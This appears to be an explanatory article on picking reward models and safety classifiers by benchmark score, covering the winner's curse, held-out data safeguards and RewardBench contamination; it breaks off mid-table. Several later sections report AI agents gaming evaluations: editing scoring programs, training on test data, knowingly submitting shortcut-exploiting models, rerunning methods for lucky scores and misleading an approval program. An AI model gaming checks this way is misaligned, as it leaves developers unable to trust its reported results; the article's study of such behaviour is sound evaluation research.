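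Testing the winner again on new items from the same source doesn't help either. A candidate that won by preferring long answers will do well again, and the developer may take this as confirmation. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example of choosing a treatment. An analyst predicts outcomes with a straight line that doesn't fit the true pattern, then picks the treatment with the highest predicted benefit. The real benefit is zero, even though treatments were randomly assigned in the data and the analyst used separate samples for choosing and evaluating.

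Changing the items can help more than adding any number of new ones. If the developer balances the set so that the shortcut's spread falls from 2 points to 0.5, the real share of a lead on 1,000 items rises from 15% to 35%.

The calculation assumes that the shortcut is unrelated to quality, but the two may be correlated. More of the lead is real if better-trained candidates are also more likely to learn the shortcut, and less is real if the candidates that rely on it most are the worst judges of content. In this example, the real share falls to zero at a correlation of −0.5, and below that a higher score indicates a worse model.

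### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four forms, and the calculations above cover only one of them.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also means choosing a favourable error | The best of 100 equal candidates appears 3.2 points too good |
| Extremal | The measure and the goal are related differently at extreme values | A reward model ranks ordinary responses well but gives its highest scores to strange ones that a policy rarely writes |
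| Causal | Someone intervenes to raise the measure, and this breaks its link with the goal | A developer trains a policy with a reward model that favours length, and the answers get longer but no better |
| Adversarial | Another agent with its own goals exploits the measure | A vendor tunes a safety classifier to a public test in order to sell it |

The winner's curse, the regression formula and the shortcut calculation all describe the regressional form of Goodhart's law, although the shortcut calculation may look causal. Manheim and Garrabrant treat an overlooked second cause of the measure as a worse case of regressional Goodhart, provided that its effects follow the distribution the person choosing had assumed for the error. Comparing finished reward models is not an intervention, because it doesn't make anyone's answers longer. Training a policy with the winner does make answers longer,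 and the same preference for length then produces the causal form. A developer may struggle to tell the two forms apart from results alone, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that they will look similar in its experiments.

None of the calculations covers the extremal form. They assume that a given lead in score predicts the same difference in quality at the top of the table as in the middle. This is true for normal distributions but fails when a few candidates have very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. With normal errors, choosing a high score still tends to find a good candidate. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores among the top candidates go with worse results.

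Sampling noise on 1,000 items is close to normal, so it won't cause this, but contamination could. If 99 candidates were not trained on the items and one has memorised enough of them to gain 10 points, that one will almost certainly win, whatever its quality. The regression formula would shrink its lead by the usual proportion and still leave it on top. Hu and Tang saw a milder version of the problem where a few of the rewrites were disastrous, and the formula for normal distributions overstated how much of a lead was real.

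There is also evidence that regressional error isn't the only problem for reward models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues derived how a reward model's accuracy would relate to overoptimization if all overoptimization were regressional and the distributions were normal. The reward models they trained didn't follow that relation closely.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* leaves out the adversarial form because the models of 2022 weren't powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. It warns that its results may no longer hold once models can do this.

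### Why older benchmarks held up

If choosing by score makes benchmarks less reliable, the effect should be clearest in the most heavily used ones. By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same two test sets, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, for nearly a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new version of each, taking images from the original sources and following the original labeling procedures as closely as they could.

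Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed. The newest and most heavily tuned classifiers lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if their accuracy had come from fitting the old test images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.69 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet.

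Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They made two other versions of the ImageNet set from images that more human labelers had recognised, and average accuracy was 14 points higher on the easiest version than on the hardest. Their results don't rule out that reuse had inflated every classifier's score by about the same amount. That would make the reported accuracies too high, but it wouldn't affect the choice between classifiers.

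*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, which gives contestants a score whenever they submit, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. The two scores stayed close even in competitions with tens of thousands of submissions. The leading entries typically dropped less than 1 point from public to private. Most of the exceptions had a very small test set (one had 90 public items) or a split that wasn't random. These findings contradicted what most researchers believed, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes them as a deep surprise.

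Results are more mixed for smaller searches. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) re-examined a large number of searches over training settings and found that in about 40% of them, selecting by validation score had led to a worse choice, at least slightly. It found no sign of this in the rest.

The regression formula explains much of this. The original ImageNet set has 50,000 images, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is only 0.18 points. The classifiers' scores ranged from 21% to 83%. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of even 5 points, more than 99% of any lead would be real. The Kaggle competition with the most submissions had 35,247, but its public test set had 249,344 items. If every submission had been equally good, independent and 80% accurate, the winner's score would have been only about a third of a point too high. Luck still mattered among the very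 best classifiers, where differences are small. The classifier that ranked first on the old ImageNet set came third on the new one, and the one that ranked fourth came first, although both scored 72.2% on the new set.

### Whether the same protections apply

Reward models and safety classifiers have some of these protections but lack the most important one, a large test set. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), test sets in machine learning typically have at least 10,000 items, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest the same number as a reasonable minimum. The original RewardBench has 2,733 distinct prompts, by Wen and colleagues' count, and RewardBench 2 has 1,865. RewardBench 2 is effectively smaller still, because its six domains count equally whatever their size. At 80% accuracy in every domain, its overall score would be about as noisy as one from a test of 1,300 equally weighted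 items.

Counting comparisons instead of prompts can make a test set look larger than it is. RM-Bench has nine comparisons for each of its 1,327 prompts, nearly 12,000 in all, but a reward model that scores one version of an answer wrongly will often score the others wrongly too. One of the Kaggle exceptions had the same weakness, because its roughly 4,000 test items were brain recordings from only seven people.

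Each of a safety classifier's error rates is measured on only part of the test set, which makes it less precise. The 62% catch rate mentioned earlier, measured on 105 harmful requests, has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. Among ten equally good, independent classifiers, the highest scorer would appear to catch about 7 percentage points more than it really does.

Reward models that share a base model and most of their training data probably make many of the same errors, although Mania and colleagues leave open whether their finding extends beyond image classification. Shared errors reduce the inflation in the winner's score more than they reduce the risk of choosing the wrong model, because similar candidates also tend to have similar true accuracies. Suppose the candidates differ on 10% of 1,000 items and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The winner's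 score is then less inflated than it would be with independent candidates, but only 15% of its lead reflects higher true accuracy. Because the candidates are so close, the developer loses little by choosing the wrong one, at least in accuracy on this kind of item.

Having 1,000 classes also protected ImageNet. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work from 2019 showing that repeated use of a test set does less damage when there are many classes. Most tests of reward models and safety classifiers get little of this protection, because comparing two responses or labelling text "safe" or "unsafe" has only two possible outcomes. For these tests, the rules for access to held-out data determine how much repeated scoring can reveal and how to limit it.

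Both 2019 studies also drew, or tried to draw, their new test items from the same source as the old ones. A classifier that recognised cows by the grass behind them would have done well on both old and new items, so the studies provide evidence about luck and reuse but almost none about shortcuts. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that changes in the data are a more pressing problem than reuse. Reward models face such changes in normal use, because training alters the policy and the reward model then has to score responses unlike those in its test set.

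## Protecting held-out data while people or AI agents compare many candidates

A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate only for a model that the developer chose without using that set. If the developer changes the model in response to a score, the next model depends partly on which items are in the set. As the developer repeats this, the set's scores stop matching the models' accuracy on new items. The winner's curse appears even when the developer lists every candidate before seeing any scores, but adapting to the scores can cause much larger errors.

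### How scores give away the test

Suppose a reward model ranks each of 1,000 test pairs at random. Its true accuracy is 50%, and its score has a standard error of 1.6 points. If a developer scores 100 such models and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 54%.

The developer could instead use the 100 scores to build a new model, by reversing the answers of every coin-tosser that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote of all 100. After the reversals, each coin-tosser is right on about 51.3% of the test pairs, and the vote is right on about 60%. On new pairs the vote is still right only half the time, because the developer has used the scores to fit it to the test's labels, without seeing any of them.

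With $n$ items and $k$ models listed in advance, the largest error grows like $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. If each model can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. These expressions leave out constants, so they describe the rate of growth and not the exact error. For $n = 1{,}000$, with natural logarithms:

| Scores seen ($k$) | $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$ | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | Score of the best coin-tosser | Score of the vote |
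|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 55% | 79% |

The difference comes from how many models the search could end with. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a standard result for this. If the search can end with any of $M$ models, then with probability $1-\delta$ every one of their scores is within

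$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. With 100 models listed in advance, $M$ is 100, and the limit at 95% confidence is 6.4 points. If the developer gets 100 yes-or-no answers and each one can change what comes next, there are up to $2^{100}$ possible paths, and the limit rises to 19 points. Full scores reveal more than yes or no, so they allow even more paths.

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies found that ordinary research rarely comes near these limits. Bertran and colleagues tested one possible reason: successful strategies can be described in a few words, too few to hold much information about particular test items. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, including a reward model trained on 160,000 pairs. Another agent then summarised each strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from the summary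 and the training data, without the validation set. The 32-token summaries were largely enough to do this.

The agents could still overfit when the researchers let them read the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. These gains disappeared when a new agent worked from the summary. As a test for overfitting, this method caught every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. A developer could use the same check on a suspiciously good candidate, but would have to train it again.

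### Three sets and one final look

The traditional safeguard is to divide the labeled data into training, tuning and final sets before training anything. The developer trains candidates on the training set and compares them on the tuning set as often as necessary. After writing down the choice, the developer scores the chosen model once on the final set and reports that score. Neither the winner's curse nor adaptation affects this score, but a shortcut that works in all three sets will still inflate it.

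Reserving data for a final test shrinks the tuning set. Suppose the developer has 3,000 labeled pairs outside the training set and keeps 1,000 for the final test. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of each tuning score rises from 0.73 to 0.89 percentage points, so the choice between candidates becomes slightly less reliable.

It's also hard to use the final test set only once. If the score is disappointing and the developer changes the model in response, the final set becomes a second tuning set. Training on the items that the model failed would make them useless for testing it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by freezing each candidate and then collecting a fresh sample to test it. This is the cleanest solution, but a team that tests a new reward model every month on 1,000 new pairs has to label 12,000 pairs a year.

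An easier compromise is to decide in advance to compare only a few finalists on the final set. With three equally good, independent finalists, the winner's score would be about 1.1 points too high on average.

### Revealing less about each score

Another approach is to keep using the same set but reveal less about the results. Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder in 2015 for machine-learning competitions. It works as follows:

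1. The organiser chooses a step, such as 1 point, and keeps track of the best score reported so far.
2. The organiser scores each new candidate privately.
3. If the candidate beats the best reported score by more than the step, the organiser reports the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, the organiser just repeats the old best score.

If the best reported score is 80%, the developer is told "80" for a candidate that scores 80.7% and "81" for one that scores 81.4%. This prevents the developer from inflating the score by combining coin-tossers in a vote. Once one coin-tosser has scored a few points above 50%, the developer is told the same number for nearly all the others, and so can't tell which ones scored below 50% and should be reversed.

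The Ladder hides real improvements smaller than the step. Two real gains of 0.6 points each would together be enough to register as a new best, but the developer would have to keep the first change without knowing whether it had helped.

Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter version in which the agents learned only whether each candidate had improved on the best so far. The agents did as well as they had with full scores, or better, so hiding the scores seems to do little harm in practice. But on a small test set, the method doesn't guarantee much about the winner. With up to 50 candidates and seven improvements, the possible error on 5,000 items is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. On 1,000 items, it rises to 5.3 and 10.5 points, which is far too large to separate candidates that are a point or two apart.

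The reusable holdout, which Dwork and co-authors introduced in 2015, compares each candidate's score on the training set with its score on the held-out set. If the two are close, it reports the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out items. If they are far apart, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. The cut-off between "close" and "far apart" also includes noise. The method can report held-out scores only a fixed number of times, after which the developer needs a new held-out set.

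For example, with a cut-off of about 2 points, a candidate that scores 86% on the training set and 85% on the held-out set gets the answer "86". One that scores 95% and 82% gets an answer near 82 and uses up part of the budget. The answers are inexact, and noise strong enough to protect 1,000 items may well hide a one-point lead. Large reward models can also fit their training data so closely that nearly every candidate would use up budget, so the developer could compare held-out scores with scores on a separate tuning set instead of the training set.

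*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for searches in which an AI system repeatedly tries to improve on the current model. A program compares each new candidate with the current model item by item and reports to the search only whether it has adopted a new model. It divides a total error allowance, such as 5%, among all the comparisons that any sequence of decisions could lead to. If the test items are a random sample that the search hasn't had access to, a 5% allowance gives a 95% probability that every model adopted during the run is better than the one it replaced.

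They tested this on classifying forest cover, with 200 rounds and up to eight candidates per round. With the competing methods, up to 20.7% of adopted changes failed to improve the model or made it worse. None of the changes adopted with their method did so. Their final models were within 0.04 percentage points of the best competitor, so the mistakes did little lasting harm in this experiment.

However, the method misses small real gains, and it misses more of them as the search goes on. Suppose a candidate and the current model differ on 10% of 1,000 items, with eight candidates per round. By the paper's formula, a true gain has to be about 3.8 points for the method to detect it reliably in the first round, and about 8.5 points by round 100, after three adoptions. With 10,000 items, the figures are 1.2 and 2.7 points.

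### Private tests, submission limits and disclosure

If the people or programs proposing candidates can read the test, no scoring rule can protect it. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) proves a form of this for statistical analyses. For any stored collection of simulated studies, there is a procedure that matches a sound analysis on every stored study but reports a false finding on almost any other data. The paper's remedy is to freeze each version before drawing new test cases.

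A less demanding remedy is to keep the test set private. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of AI agents, describes a plan to publish its tasks and logs but require an access agreement for some of the grading code and the hidden test data. Outsiders can't check private data for wrong labels and have to trust whoever keeps it. Scores can also still reveal the answers, as the coin-tossers show, so a private test needs a limit on submissions too.

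Limiting the number of submissions reduces score inflation. The vote of coin-tossers scores only 53% after ten submissions, compared with 79% after 1,000. But with a limit of ten, a developer with 100 candidates must use a tuning set to choose which ten to submit, and may leave out the best one. A limit also fails if a team can open more accounts.

Disclosing every candidate lets readers allow for the error that comes from choosing the best score, though it doesn't reduce that error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous responses. It found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

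The best of 27 equally good, independent variants would score about two standard errors too high. The real inflation may have been smaller, but a reader who sees only the published score cannot estimate it. With all 27 scores, the reader could use their spread to estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck. Companies have a reason to object, because publishing all the scores would reveal unreleased models and failed experiments.

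### Holding out whole models

A final set from the same source as the tuning set can't show how a candidate will handle a new kind of case. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, faced this problem when they built a program to predict the effects of training data. The program estimates the probability that training a given language model on a given dataset will make a failure such as deception or flattery more common. The researchers had to make the same kind of choice between candidates as people selecting a reward model or safety classifier.

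All the candidates used the same four inputs, including how common the failure usually is and how strongly the dataset seems to encourage bad behaviour. The simplest candidate was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The others, which included a small neural network and combinations of decision trees, were more flexible. The researchers scored the candidates by AUROC, the probability that a candidate gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

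| Cases used for scoring | Logistic regression | Flexible models |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set: new datasets, but language models also used in training | 0.92 | up to 0.95 |
| Each training language model left out in turn | 0.80 | 0.78–0.80 |
| Test set: new datasets and five stronger language models | 0.79 | 0.74–0.77 |

The best flexible models scored highest on the validation set. But that set contained only language models that were also in the training data, so a flexible model could score well by learning the peculiarities of those language models. The program was meant to make predictions about new and stronger language models.

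The researchers therefore left out each of the twelve training models in turn, trained every candidate on the data from the other eleven, and had it predict the results for the model left out. Every AUROC fell sharply, the flexible candidates lost their lead, and logistic regression came first by a very small margin. The researchers chose it for this reason, without using the test set, and it then did best on the five stronger models.

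The evidence for logistic regression is weaker than it may look from the table. When the researchers left out whole language models, logistic regression and the best flexible model had the same score after rounding, so that check mostly removed a misleading lead and didn't establish a clear winner. The test set had 426 cases from only five language models. When the researchers tried 200 other random ways of holding out models and datasets, the AUROC of the chosen method ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, so a difference of 0.02 to 0.05 on one test set could be partly luck.

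Even so, the method is useful whenever a model will face new kinds of input. The developer can leave out all the responses from one language model at a time for a reward model, or all the prompts that use one kind of attack for a safety classifier. If the ranking of candidates changes, the original validation score probably reflected familiarity with the sources.

Each group left out requires another training run for every candidate. These runs take little compute for a formula with four inputs but may take too much for a large reward model. The developer could instead exclude the responses of two or three recent language models from all training and use those responses only to choose between candidates.

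### When an AI agent runs the search

AI agents can make far more comparisons than people can. The search by Sun and colleagues could consider 1,600 candidates in one run. An agent that can edit files and run programs can also raise the score without improving the model, by changing the scoring program or using data it shouldn't.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured both problems on three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. They used two small language models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Some agents followed a script that attacked the evaluation in both ways. Others were simply told to improve the score. The researchers varied what the agents could reach:

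| Protection | Scripted agents: changed the score | Scripted agents: used test data | Unscripted agents: changed the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring with a clean copy of the code | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No access to test data during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stopped one problem but had no effect on the other, so a developer needs both. Scoring with clean code increased the typical running time of the unscripted agents by 25–31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the two protections together added only about 2%.

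Any edit that altered the scoring program or how it reported results counted as an attempt, so the 50% figure may include edits that models this small made by mistake. The rate was the same for both language models, and each of the two agent designs accounted for half the runs, so one design may have edited the scoring program every time and the other never. The unscripted agents made no recorded attempt to use test data in training, but the logging could miss files that an agent opened through a separate program.

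Locking the scoring program doesn't stop a model from relying on a shortcut in the data. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents artificial prediction tasks and told them not to change the scoring program. Each task had a public test set, which the agents could use to improve their models, and a hidden one without the shortcut. Two AI judges then used the agent's work and both scores to decide whether the submitted model relied on the shortcut.

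| What could raise the public score | Runs judged to have exploited it |
|---|---|
| Training and public test items came from the same sources | 82.5% |
| Training data contained near-copies of public test items | 72.5% |
| Labels were random, so only fitting the public labels could help | 16.3% |

Across all three tasks, the rate was 57.1%, ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that recorded any, its rate was 46.8%.

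On the task with random labels, accuracy fell by a median of 25 points from the public to the hidden test in runs that the judges flagged, and by 0.5 points in the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm that they were right. They agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs. On 25 mostly difficult cases that people also labeled, each judge agreed with the human label 76% of the time.

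The judges were also told to flag models that had picked up the shortcut through ordinary optimisation, so the 57.1% figure doesn't measure deliberate cheating. A standard method could easily exploit near-copies without the agent noticing them. But in 59% of the runs that both judges flagged, the agent had described the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid, and submitted the model anyway. The model is equally bad for the developer whether or not the agent noticed the problem.

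Telling the agents not to exploit such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8 points, although that could be chance. Asking agents to assess each experiment's validity as they recorded it didn't help.

Newer agents vary just as widely. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CHEATBENCH*, tested nine on tasks such as mathematics, writing and software engineering, each with an opportunity to cheat. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. These rates aren't comparable with those from BAITBENCH, because most CHEATBENCH tasks count an attempt to cheat even if it fails. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low rate only means that an agent didn't take the opportunities in their tests. Where possible, a developer should keep the scoring program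 and the final data out of an agent's reach rather than rely on having picked a trustworthy one.

### Keeping agents away from the final test

A project by Anthropic and its fellows programme shows how several of these precautions work together. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller language models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and produced around 150 scored methods.

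The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks without ever seeing the test items. They submitted a trained model, and a separate program returned the results. For each benchmark, the program measured the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, and calculated the share of it that the new model had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which makes it harder to win by exploiting a single test. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would average 40% but have a geometric mean of zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

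The agents had no access to two further tests: a hidden benchmark for each kind of behaviour, and Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers chose the leading method that scored highest on the hidden benchmark, then tested it with Petri. They point out that this choice made the hidden benchmark a validation set, so only Petri remained an untouched test.

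The improvements carried over fairly well to other tests. For all ten kinds of behaviour, the method that led on the visible benchmarks also beat the original model on the hidden one. The chosen methods also did better than the original model in almost every comparison in the Petri audits. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not carry over. Beating the untrained original model is also a weak test, and the researchers acknowledge that the highest of about 150 noisy scores overstates how well that method performs.

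A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In most of the others, agents had tried to make their training data imitate a benchmark or to mislead the program that approved their plans. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a repeat. Averaging the scores from all runs of an unchanged method, instead of keeping the highest, would remove the incentive to repeat it.

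The true number may be higher, because the monitor used the same language model as the agents and might share their blind spots. The researchers also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In a later experiment, an agent improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using Petri itself as the target. The agent tried more than 50 solutions, and the best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent chose its solution by that score, Petri could no longer serve as an independent test of the result.

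## Checking the leaders for leaked test items and learned test quirks

A developer can keep a private test away from the people and programs that train candidates, but can't do this with a public benchmark. Anyone can download its prompts and responses, and many candidates start from data or language models that someone else made. Before trusting the top few scores, the developer should look for signs that those models have seen the test or learned its quirks.

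| Check | What it requires | What a bad result shows | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for test items | The training data | Test items or similar text were there, though they may not have raised the score | Reworded copies, and items the base model saw earlier |
| Compare scores on an old and a new test | A newer test of similar skills | The old score flattered this model more than its rivals, for some unknown reason | Quirks that both tests share |
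| Remove a feature that shouldn't matter and score again | The model and the test items | The model relied on that feature | Every other quirk |

### Searching the training data

The best-documented case involves about 80,000 preference pairs that the company Skywork AI collected from public sources. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes two reward models trained on these pairs, one of which led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. Nathan Lambert, who helped create RewardBench, reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* that the pairs included prompts from the benchmark.

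The overlap came mainly through Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Magpie method gives a language model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model writes a plausible user message and then answers it. Lambert hadn't expected such data to contain test items, because nobody supplies any prompts. He thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the test prompts, which the model then reproduced. Meta could have done this without training on a test, since some RewardBench prompts came from popular training sets.

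Lambert's script splits each prompt into every possible run of 7 to 13 consecutive words, and flags a training prompt if it shares even one run with a RewardBench prompt. It ignores the responses. He listed the matches for 20 subsets of RewardBench, which fall into four groups:

| Part of RewardBench | Matches |
|---|---|
| Maths | 233 |
| Code, in six programming languages | 297 |
| Safety | 65 |
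| Chat and instruction following | 78 |
| Total | 673 |

RewardBench has 2,985 items, so at most 23% of them had a match. The code subsets contain the same problems in different programming languages, and each subset had between 44 and 53 matches, so their 297 matches probably come from only about 50 distinct problems.

Lambert released a copy of the data without the matching pairs and added a flag to the leaderboard for models known to have trained on the original. The Skywork team released its own cleaned version, v0.2, but removed matching pairs only from Magpie Ultra. The team ran Lambert's script on both versions:

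| | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 5,402 | 673 |
| Cleaned data (v0.2) | 445 | 460 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but 68% of the affected RewardBench prompts still had a match in the data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) therefore overstates the cleaning when it calls the benchmark score of a model trained on v0.2 "decontaminated".

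The Skywork team also found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in Preference 700K and for 381 in Nectar, both widely used to train reward models. Flagging only models trained on the Skywork data would therefore miss many affected models.

### Whether the overlap raised the scores

The Magpie pairs had responses from Llama and labels from a different reward model, so a shared prompt doesn't reveal which response the test counts as correct. A developer can check whether the overlap raised the score by removing the matching pairs, retraining and comparing scores.

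When the Skywork team did this with v0.2, the smaller model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3. In the reasoning category, which covers maths and code and so had most of the matches, the smaller model gained 0.5 points and the larger one 2.0. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. The team suspected that the preferences in many of the removed pairs differed from those in RewardBench.

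So the leaked prompts probably didn't put the Skywork models at the top. It's less clear that cleaning the data improved them, because random variation between training runs could explain gains of half a point. In the team's later measurements on RM-Bench, the smaller model's score fell from 71.8 to 64.7 after cleaning, and the larger model's fell from 68.5 to 67.6.

If retraining costs too much, or the developer doesn't have the full training recipe, they can instead score the matched and unmatched test items separately. The matched items may be easier, so the developer should compare the gap between the two scores with the same gap for a reward model that never trained on the matched items.

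A model can also overfit a benchmark without training on its items. The Skywork team raised the larger model's RewardBench score to 96.8 by filtering its data further. The team held back the new models, partly because it couldn't tell whether the higher scores reflected better reward models or overfitting.

### What a search for matching words can miss

Suppose a test includes the question "Which planet in the solar system has the most moons?" with Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune as choices A to D. A training prompt might contain the same question reworded as "Of all the planets orbiting the Sun, which one has the largest number of moons?" The two versions share no run of seven words, so Lambert's script would miss the match.

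Reordering the choices can also hide a copy. The question has ten words, so a filter that searches for seven matching words in a row will still find it. A 13-word match would have to include some of the choices. If Saturn now comes first, the longest shared run is 11 words, the question plus the letter A, so a 13-word filter misses the copy. Requiring longer runs causes fewer false alarms but makes the filter more likely to miss a slightly altered copy.

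Short runs instead cause false alarms, because unrelated prompts often share stock phrases. The Skywork team later found that about 23% of the training pairs its filter had flagged were false alarms, even though the filter used runs of 13 words.

Searching the preference data also doesn't show what the base model was trained on before it became a reward model. Training and test data can be related even if they share no text. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language models used as judges favour models trained on data from a language model related to the judge, and that this bias is hard to detect. Similarly, if one language model labels both a reward model's training pairs and its test items, the reward model could score higher by learning the labelling model's preferences, and a search for matching text would not detect this.

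### Comparing an old test with a new one

A new test helps because candidates have had less chance to train on or adapt to it. The developer should look for a candidate whose score falls further than those of others with similar old scores. A general fall in scores isn't informative, because the new test may be harder. Leading reward models, for example, score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, but the new items are harder and offer four responses instead of two.

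ArmoRM and InternLM2-20B scored 90.4 and 90.2 on the original RewardBench, but 66.5 and 56.3 on RewardBench 2. These scores don't show whether InternLM2-20B fitted the old test too closely or is just weak at skills that only the new one covers, such as following precise instructions.

The larger Skywork model scored 75.8 on RewardBench 2, within a point of the best earlier reward model, even though most of the new test's prompts were previously unpublished. This is further evidence that its lead on the old test didn't depend on leaked prompts.

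Malik and colleagues' suspicion of "metric capture" in the first RewardBench also rests on a comparison of old and new scores. These agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own. Contamination or tuning to the benchmark could explain the difference. But the team's own models shared training code and drew on the same two data collections, so their scores may well have agreed more closely anyway.

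Even if some models had seen leaked items or learned the test's quirks, the old RewardBench was still useful. Across 24 reward models from before mid-2025, published scores on the old and new versions correlate at about 0.87. The old version was less helpful for comparing high-scoring models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve results on other benchmarks.

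### A model that led on every benchmark

*Skywork-Reward-V2* introduced a second generation of reward models, trained on 26 million preference pairs, up from 80,000 for the first generation. For an experimental version with eight billion parameters, the team added 14 million pairs it had previously discarded, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses. This version scored higher than every other reward model on all seven benchmarks in the paper.

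Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found these results too good to accept without checking. One reason was that the new model did best on both RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part of PPE, even though scores on the two had a correlation of only 0.03 in the Skywork paper.

The correlation of 0.03 is fragile. The published scores of the same 24 earlier reward models give a similar figure, 0.04, but removing one model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, raises it to 0.31. That model ties for the highest score on RewardBench 2 and has the lowest on PPE. Even a correlation near zero among older models wouldn't rule out a new model that is better at both tasks, but it does mean that a developer can't assume the winner on one benchmark will do well on another.

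Wang also noted that the team hadn't released the training data and that the paper didn't test the models by using them to train a policy. He was most surprised by the result on JudgeBench, a test built partly from difficult reasoning problems. The new model outputs only a score, but it did about as well as o3-mini, a language model that can write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

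Another of his arguments is weaker than it looked. He wrote that a reward model built on Llama 3.1 beat one built on the newer Qwen3 by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, even though both trained on identical preference data, and suggested that Llama might already have seen some of the test material. But those gaps match the Llama model that trained on the extra 14 million pairs. The published gaps between the two models that did train on the same data are smaller, at 10.2 and 6.6 points.

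### Removing an instruction that shouldn't matter

Wang didn't have the training data, so he couldn't search it for test items and changed the test instead. The knowledge section of JudgeBench has 154 items based on multiple-choice questions. Each prompt ends with an instruction for the language model to repeat its chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK", probably to make answers easier to extract. A reward model can judge which response is right without the repeated string, because each response also gives the letter once before it.

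Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses, then scored five Skywork models again. A model that relied only on the content should do about equally well on both versions. His results, with the drops also converted to items, were:

| Skywork model | Original | After removal | Drop in points | Drop in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
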